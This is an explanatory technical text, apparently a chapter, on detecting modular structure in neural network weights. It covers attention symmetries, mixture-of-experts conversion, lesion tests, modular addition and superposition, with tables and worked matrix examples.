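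RMSNorm normally multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. If the analyst moves these numbers into the neighbouring weight matrices, any rotation of the residual stream preserves the network's function. Each new coordinate can then be an arbitrary mixture of the original ones.

### Mixing coordinates inside a head

The coordinates inside a head always have some freedom of this kind. A head computes how much one token attends to another from the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, which are both short lists of numbers. With residual coordinates as rows and head coordinates as columns, as in the list-sorting model, this score depends on W_Q and W_K only through W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_QM and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. No activation function separates the two matrices, so nothing singles out individual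 head coordinates the way φ singles out neurons.

A small example shows why a diagonal in W_Q or W_K alone means little:

```
             W_Q          W_K         W_Q W_Kᵀ
before      1   1        2   0         2   1
            1  -1        0   1         2  -1

after       1   0        2   2         2   1
            0   1        1  -1         2  -1
```

Both versions of the head compute the same attention scores, but the diagonal has moved from W_K to W_Q. The same holds for the value and output matrices, whose product determines what the head adds to the residual stream. The products don't depend on M, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) studies them for that reason. Li and Shen also compare these products when they match heads between two models.

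Many current models limit this freedom through rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that only changes compatible with these rotations preserve the function. The analyst can rotate and rescale the coordinates within each pair but cannot mix pairs. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 128² = 16,384 to 128, which follows from the formulas in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026).

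RoPE rotates each pair of query and key coordinates at its own speed, so swapping two pairs would give them the wrong speeds. Exchanging the two coordinates within a pair would reverse its direction of rotation. The query and key coordinates therefore generally can't be reordered. The value and output coordinates don't rotate, so they can still be reordered or mixed. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that in grouped-query attention, heads that share a value matrix must also share any rotation of its coordinates.

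### Dividing a layer into experts

Grouping feed-forward neurons can save computation. A mixture of experts is a layer divided into groups of neurons, called experts, with a router that chooses a few experts for each token so that the model can skip the rest. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) converted ordinary feed-forward layers into this form without changing their weights. They used T5 language models with ReLU, in which few neurons are active at a time. In a version of T5 with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons.

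Two methods were tried for dividing the neurons into equal groups of 32, called experts. The first applied a balanced version of k-means to the neurons' incoming weights. The second built a graph of the neurons and divided it to keep strong connections within groups. The strength of the connection between two neurons was the product of their activations, summed over the training inputs for which both were active. A compensated permutation places each group's neurons next to each other, and the layer computes exactly the same function as long as every expert runs.

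The resulting heatmap doesn't have to be block-diagonal, because each expert can still read from and add to every residual coordinate. The neurons are grouped by which ones are active together, so the blocks would appear in a table of each neuron's activation on each token.

The converted models kept more than 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two groupings with random groups in the 700-million-parameter model, using 20% of the neurons. The table shows accuracy on three tests: judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and reading comprehension.

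| Groups | Choice of experts | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | all neurons | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar weights | ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar weights | trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Active together | trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

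The ideal choice of experts saves no work, because it computes every neuron first and then keeps the experts with the largest total activation. With that choice, even random groups came within about two points of the original layer's accuracy. If 5% of neurons are active at random, about 81% of random groups of 32 contain at least one active neuron, so many active neurons must be discarded when only 20% of the groups are kept. The small loss in accuracy suggests that most of the discarded neurons mattered little. Good accuracy after conversion is therefore weak evidence that the layer has natural groups.

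With a trained router, the non-random groups scored one to four points higher than the random ones, probably because they make it easier to predict which experts an input needs. Groups based on weights did about as well as groups based on activity, so a neuron's incoming weights appear to contain much of the information about which other neurons it works with. However, the random baseline was a single grouping, made by cutting the layer's stored order into runs of 32, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between random groupings.

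### Experts in newer language models

Zhang and colleagues also found that some experts ran for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) account for this difference when grouping neurons in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*. They record which ten neurons are most active for each token in a small sample of text. The neurons that appear most often form a shared group that always runs. A balanced assignment algorithm divides the rest into experts of equal size whose neurons tend to be active for the same tokens. The router needs no training because it uses the activation of one typical neuron from each expert.

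After conversion at 25% sparsity and brief further training, Llama-2 7B, a gated model, averaged 63.4% accuracy on five tests of reasoning and common sense. The original model averaged 68.9%, so the converted model kept 92% of the original's accuracy. EMoE, an earlier method that clusters neurons by their weights, averaged 58.4%. LLaMA-MoE averaged 41.2%, and guessing would give about 35%.

LLaMA-MoE uses random groups of equal size, which its developers found more effective than the other divisions they tried, according to *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025). This is compatible with the result of Pei and colleagues, because LLaMA-MoE was designed for further training on 200 billion tokens, while Pei and colleagues gave every method only 2,048 text samples. Long training can adapt the weights to an arbitrary division, much as it did in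 small MLPs with clusterable initialisation. The comparison by Pei and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, though, because only their method has a shared group that always runs.

Two other methods need no training. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) groups neurons by their gate activations and sets the size of the shared group layer by layer, because the balance between general and specialised neurons varies with depth. *MLPMoE* (Novikov, 2025) slices the layer without clustering and adds up the slices' outputs. In an 8-billion-parameter model, removing about 20% of the feed-forward weights after slicing kept perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within about 2% of the original. Any layer can be sliced like this, so dividing it into experts doesn't show that the neurons in each expert belong together.

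### Arrowheads in attention patterns

In a 2026 study, Ermakov applied pattern masks to attention heads in GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The study reorders attention patterns, not weights. An attention pattern is a table for one head and one text, in which row i shows how token i divides its attention among itself and earlier tokens. Reordering the table rearranges the tokens, and a different text gives a different table.

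The study tested all 1,264 heads in the three models on 20 Wikipedia passages of about 512 tokens. For each head and passage, the search fitted nine masks, including bands, blocks and an arrowhead, and used the mask with the best density-normalised score as the label. For any mask, the search could keep the original token order if that scored better.

| Model | Arrowhead labels | Labels changed by reordering |
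|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 23% |

In an attention pattern, the hub of an arrowhead is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from most of the others. Blocks were the most common label in the first three or four layers of each model, and arrowheads were the most common in most of the later layers, although blocks were again the most common in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The blocks mostly came from heads that attend to a wide stretch of nearby tokens. For 74% to 84% of the block labels, the original order scored within 1% of the best order found, so reordering revealed little that was not already visible.

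Reordering made much more difference in the largest model because its sink was not always the first token. The arrowhead mask has its hub in the first row and column, which belong to the first token in the original order. On five of the 20 passages, all beginning with "The", the sink was a different token, and fewer than 2% of heads received an arrowhead label in the original order. Reordering moved the sink to the front and changed 83% to 85% of the labels on these passages, compared with only 3% to 5% on the other 15. The overall figure of 23% therefore depends heavily on the choice of passages (95% interval 8% to 39%).

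Arrowhead labels were stable, with 96% to 99% agreement across passages, compared with 64% to 74% for heads that usually had another label. The winning scores were about a tenth of those for the same tables in random order. This is a weak control, because Ermakov did not search for the best order of a randomised table. Four simple measurements, including how widely a head spreads its attention and how far back it attends, predicted 81% to 89% of the labels, so for many heads the label summarises properties that one can measure without reordering.

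### Ten thousand neurons

Each feed-forward layer of Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons. An n³ method needs about 1.3 trillion steps for that many, roughly 10,000 times as many as for 512. In Ermakov's timings on one processor core, the assignment steps from a single start took 0.4 seconds for 500 neurons, 8.3 seconds for 2,000 and 479 seconds for 8,000. Scaling the last figure by (11,008/8,000)³ ≈ 2.6 gives about 21 minutes per layer, or 11 hours for the model's 32 layers.

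Fitting nine masks to every layer, and to 50 shuffled copies of each as controls, would take 9 × 51 × 11 hours, or about seven months on one core. The runs are independent, so 100 cores could finish in a little over two days. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the timings are for square matrices, while the feed-forward matrices of Llama-2 7B have only 4,096 entries along their shorter side.

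The calculation is much faster if the residual coordinates stay in a fixed order, because a single linear assignment then finds the best order of the neurons. Each neuron's penalty is the sum of the penalties from its gate row, input row and output column, and the assignment takes roughly two minutes per layer by the same scaling. However, the stored residual order is arbitrary, so a band or block mask has little meaning until the analyst has chosen a better order for the whole model. The analyst could choose that order using one layer and test it on the others.

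Once the residual coordinates of two models are aligned, matching their neurons also requires solving a linear assignment problem for each layer. Li and Shen start from this matching when they merge models with more than a billion parameters. They then adjust the rotations and other continuous transformations by gradient descent, but keep the permutations fixed because learning permutations is inefficient in large models.

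Ermakov suggests three ways to speed up searches over both axes: considering only a few candidate positions for each neuron, ordering coarse groups before refining them, and using approximate assignment methods on graphics processors. The study tested none of these, but it did test a simpler shortcut for attention patterns, labelling each head from a random 128 of its 512 tokens. The result matched the full label only about 40% of the time, because gaps between the sampled tokens break up bands and blocks. Continuous passages of 128 tokens worked better, and 91% to 95% of heads had the same most common label as with the longer passages. Feed-forward layers have no equivalent of a continuous passage, because their neurons are stored in an arbitrary order.

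## What does the structure say about what a network has learned?

A block in a reordered matrix shows that certain neurons are strongly connected. Showing that they also do one job, such as recognising wheels, requires a separate test. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes structural modularity, which concerns the weights (many connections inside each group and few between groups), from functional modularity, which concerns the neurons' activity and the information it represents. A heatmap of weights is direct evidence only of structural modularity.

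One such test is lesioning, in which the experimenter switches off a group of neurons and measures what the network can no longer do. If the group has a single function, switching it off should impair that function and little else.

### Switching off groups of neurons

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran lesion tests on image classifiers. They grouped neurons by spectral clustering, using either the absolute weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. A group could span several layers, so they switched off its neurons one layer at a time. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off each of 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

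They summarised the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic uses each group's rank among the 20 sets:

F = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p is 0.025 for a group that does more damage than all 19 random sets, and 0.975 for one that does less than all of them. F averages 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from a group and μ is the average damage from its random sets. It equals 1 when the groups do as much damage as random sets.

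Hod and colleagues also used feature visualisation, adjusting the pixels of an image to excite a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, those neurons probably respond to related features. The table shows the results of both tests for groups found by clustering the whole network at once.

| Network | Groups from | Damage, F | Damage, effect | Excitation, F | Excitation, effect |
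|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| MLP, digits | activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small CNN, digits | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, digits | activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
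| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | activations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

They also repeated every test with groups found separately for each layer. F was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of all 20 lesion experiments, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five. The two can disagree because a first place raises F far more than a last place lowers it. If half the groups ranked first and half ranked last, F would be 1.86. The clustering therefore found some groups that are very important to the network and others that matter less than random neurons do.

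This pattern could arise even if the neurons in a group didn't share a function. The random sets matched each group in size and layer but not in the strength of its neurons. If a group happened to contain a layer's strongest neurons, removing it would do a lot of damage whatever those neurons did.

The excitation test comes closer to measuring whether a group does a single job, and F was significant in 15 of 20 cases. However, the groups did not correspond to classes. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly the damage fell across classes, and the groups beat random sets in only two of 20 cases. A group may instead detect a feature that many classes share, but these tests cannot identify that feature.

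Groups based on weights did about as well as groups based on activations, so the weights contain information about function. Some groups might just be sets of near-duplicate neurons. Hod and colleagues argue that clustering by activations should collect duplicates more efficiently, yet the groups it produced were not consistently more important. Their other check used networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty, but the paper prints the same figures for that check's lesion results and its visualisation results, presumably by mistake.

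The clearest link between structure and function comes from their MLPs for adding two half-width digits placed side by side, a task similar to the "different" task described earlier. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so much less. Neurons grouped by their weights have to share some inputs, but the clustering didn't require the division to fall between the two digits.

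### How separate do the groups have to be?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, imposed a modular structure on a network and measured the function of each module. The network had two recurrent modules of 100 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The correct output was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and needed only one bit from the other module.

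They varied p, the share of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. This sets the modularity:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the modules are separate. Three tests then measured whether each module specialised in its own digit. One test compared how accurately a small readout, retrained from each module, could identify each digit.

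At Q = 0.35, the modules could have little or no specialisation. Two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules. By the formula, Q = 0.35 corresponds to p ≈ 0.18, so only about 15% of each module's connections lead to the other module. In the ordinary MLPs described earlier, divided into 12 groups, typically around 70% or more of a group's connection strength went to other groups. The weak blocks in those networks are therefore poor evidence that the groups have specialised functions.

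Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 neurons and added a test that switches off a module. Specialisation was again weak even at Q above 0.4. It also depended on the data. The modules did not specialise when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then gave a lot of information about the other. Two networks with equally separate modules can therefore divide a task among their modules quite differently.

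### Starting from the function

Some later studies look for neurons that work together without requiring them to form a block in the weights. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's next word on ten million prompts. They linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together and divided the resulting graph into groups.

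One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", but it becomes "crucial" when the six neurons are switched off. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions don't change. The median divergence was 4.99 with the six neurons switched off, while switching off six random neurons kept the divergence near zero for most prompts. Random neurons are a weak control, since few neurons have much influence on any one prediction.

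In a more convincing reverse test, they switched off almost all of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those six layers, keeping only the group and four neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts. The median KL divergence was 0.053, so these few neurons could largely replace the six layers' feed-forward computation on this task. Removing any single neuron in the group did almost no damage, so removing neurons one at a time would not have revealed the group.

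The six neurons are in different layers, so they could never form a block in a single weight matrix. Such groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. The remaining prompts may involve many more neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, selected individual weights instead of neurons. They trained MLPs on five related arithmetic tasks, silenced each weight in turn and kept the weights that mattered most for one task. The reduced network still did that task fairly well but did worse on the others. With a strong L1 penalty, the important weights in the deepest hidden-layer matrix mostly served single tasks. Their median specialisation score was 0.88, compared with 0.28 without the penalty. The first layer remained largely shared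 between tasks. One neuron can have weights for several tasks, so dividing neurons into groups can miss specialisation among the weights.

There is also evidence that neurons with related functions tend to be in the same groups in transformers. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) selected neurons for particular classes of images in a vision transformer. These neurons fell into fewer of the groups made by MoEfication, the method from the previous section, than random neurons did. This pattern was stronger in earlier layers.

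### Modular addition

In networks trained on modular addition, researchers know what the groups of neurons compute. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo p, with p = 23. Each neuron's weights followed a wave with a single frequency k:

- The incoming weight from number j was close to α cos(2πkj/p + φ).
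- The outgoing weight to answer j was close to β cos(2πkj/p + 2φ).

The frequency k and phase φ varied between neurons, and the layer as a whole used all 11 possible frequencies. A wave has large values across the whole row, so the neurons form no blocks in the original matrix. This small example for p = 5 has two possible frequencies:

```
          original inputs                     Fourier inputs
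        0     1     2     3     4           cos1 sin1 cos2 sin2
n1    2.0   1.6  -1.0  -2.2  -0.3      n1    2    1    0    0
n2    2.0  -1.0  -0.3   1.6  -2.2      n3    1    2    0    0
n3    1.0   2.2   0.4  -2.0  -1.6      n2    0    0    2    1
n4    1.0   0.4  -1.6   2.2  -2.0      n4    0    0    1    2
```

Every entry in the left-hand matrix is non-zero, so reordering its rows and columns cannot produce blocks. The right-hand matrix expresses the same weights as sums of cosine and sine waves. For example, n1's weights are twice the cosine wave of frequency 1 plus the sine wave. Listing n3 next to n1 then completes the blocks. Producing them required only a permutation of the hidden neurons, along with a change of basis for the inputs that makes each new column a mixture of the old ones.

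An analyst could find the groups without knowing about waves by taking the dot product of each pair of rows in the left-hand matrix. The result is 10 for n1 and n3 and for n2 and n4, and zero for every other pair. Rotating the inputs doesn't change these dot products, so a table of them has blocks whichever basis the inputs are in. The method should also work on He and colleagues' network, because waves of different frequencies have a dot product of zero, while waves of the same frequency have a nonzero dot product unless their phases are a quarter-turn apart.

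According to the formulas, a neuron's contribution to answer j for inputs x and y includes the term cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), which is largest at the correct answer. The contribution also includes terms that depend on the neuron's phase, but these mostly cancel within a group because the group's phases are spread evenly. Each group therefore contributes one wave, and the waves of all the groups add up to a peak at the correct answer.

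Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported this pattern before the 2026 study, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which examined a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. In 433 of its 512 neurons, one frequency per neuron explained more than 85% of the variance in activity. The outgoing weights of the 44 neurons with frequency 14 had sizeable components only at that frequency. Removing any of the network's five main frequencies from its output greatly increased the error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These experiments removed frequencies rather than groups of neurons, but each group contributes to the output almost entirely at its own frequency, so removing a group would probably have had a similar effect.

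The match between incoming and outgoing weights is the kind of held-out evidence described in the section on controls. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), 95.94% of neurons, averaged over 15 training runs, had the same dominant frequency in their weights from both inputs and to the output. With 48 frequencies about equally common, an unrelated output frequency would match about 2% of the time. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found similar single-frequency neurons in networks that generalised steadily and in networks that generalised only long after memorising the training data, so the pattern can't be used to tell which way a network learned.

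Even here, the groups do not determine the whole algorithm. Two proposed methods for modular addition, "clock" and "pizza", both use waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the terms of either method explain 81% of the variance in the other's output, so a good fit alone cannot identify the method. A better test is whether adding the pizza terms to the clock terms improves the fit. Adding them raised the explained share of the variance by 0.19 for an artificial pizza output, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, so the trained networks did not appear to use the pizza method.

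### Parts that no permutation can separate

A 2×2 matrix shows why a permutation is sometimes not enough:

```
original        rotated by 45 degrees
3  0                 2  1
0  1                 1  2
```

The original matrix multiplies the first input by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The rotated matrix does the same to the sum and difference of its inputs, which it processes independently. For example, it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. But all four of its entries are non-zero in any order, and even the best ordering leaves 20% of the squared weight off the diagonal.

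Allowing rotations would solve this problem, but the singular value decomposition could then make any matrix diagonal, even a random one, by rotating (and possibly reflecting) its two sides. A diagonal obtained this way is not evidence of learned structure, so the change of basis needs a separate justification. In modular addition, the task gives a reason to use the waves, and the activation function fixes the hidden neurons, so only the input side can rotate.

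Superposition creates a different obstacle. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, which can work if few features are active at once. Here two neurons, without an activation function, store three features:

```
        f1     f2     f3
n1    1.00  -0.50  -0.50
n2    0.00   0.87  -0.87
```

The output layer uses the same weights in the other direction, then applies ReLU. When only f1 is active, the neurons have the values 1 and 0, and the three outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before ReLU and 1, 0 and 0 after it. The network reproduces f2 and f3 equally well when each is active alone. When f1 and f2 are both active, their outputs each fall to 0.5 because the features share neurons.

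Copying each of the three features is a separate job, but two neurons can form at most two groups, so no ordering can give each job its own block. In lesion tests, switching off either neuron affects more than one feature. Switching off n1 removes f1 completely and reduces f2 and f3 to 0.75. Switching off n2 leaves f1 intact but makes f2 and f3 indistinguishable.

A network can have many modules even if its weight matrices have no blocks. The modules may be mixtures of neurons, share neurons through superposition, or spread across layers. Failing to find blocks is evidence only against modules made of separate sets of neurons in the layers searched.

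### Blocks that come from something else

Blocks can come from the input data, so a block is not necessarily a module. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on inputs that formed clusters and found that many neurons' weights aligned with the directions of a single cluster. Sorting the neurons by cluster would show clear groups, but these would partly reflect the distribution of the data. A neuron aligned with one cluster did not always respond only to that cluster, so a clear group of weights may not have a single meaning.

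Differences in neuron scale can also create or hide groups. Many CNNs use batch normalisation, which divides each channel's values by their spread σ and multiplies them by a learned number γ. Two channels with identical incoming weights and the same γ would look equally bright in a heatmap of the raw weights. But if their spreads are 0.1 and 10, the weights affect the normalised output a hundred times more strongly in the first channel than in the second. Hod and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant, before clustering.

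Pruning makes almost any network easier to divide, as described earlier, but it can still help find parts that are known to exist. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) clusters neurons in pruned networks to find the simpler functions that make up a larger one. Its modularity score compares divisions into several groups, so the method adds a separate test for whether the neurons should be divided at all. Anyone analyzing a pruned layer needs a similar test.

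### Labels on the rows and columns

A reordered heatmap shows which neurons connect, but it usually identifies them only by number. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) label the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 with feature visualisations, images that strongly activate each neuron. They compare these labels to the variable names a programmer assigns when working out what a compiled program does.

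Voss and colleagues' example of a car neuron shows what labels add. The neuron's incoming weights form a small filter, and the researchers made an image of what the weights at each position respond to. The upper positions responded to windows and the lower ones to wheels. A heatmap sorted by weight could show that the neuron connects strongly to certain channels, but not that it responds to windows above wheels. An experimenter can test this specific claim by moving the wheels or switching off the wheel detectors.

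Labels can also explain why several neurons belong together. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine patterns on one side of an image patch and coarse patterns on the other. Voss and colleagues split the incoming weights of six such neurons into a fine-pattern component and a coarse-pattern component, which the neurons combine in different spatial arrangements. The six neurons might look like one block in a heatmap, but the labels show both what they share and how they differ.

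A label can mislead when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, since one image may show only one of them. Such neurons are common in InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which compress information into a few channels. Voss and colleagues often skip these layers by multiplying the weight matrices on either side, ignoring activation functions. The product connects neurons with clearer labels, but it can hide connections that cancel:

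```
 first matrix      second matrix      product
      1               1   1              0
     -1
```

With ReLU between the matrices, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, so it depends on the input. The product of the matrices is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input has no effect. Voss and colleagues found this problem in neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. These neurons respond to a change in either direction, and the two directions cancelled in the product.
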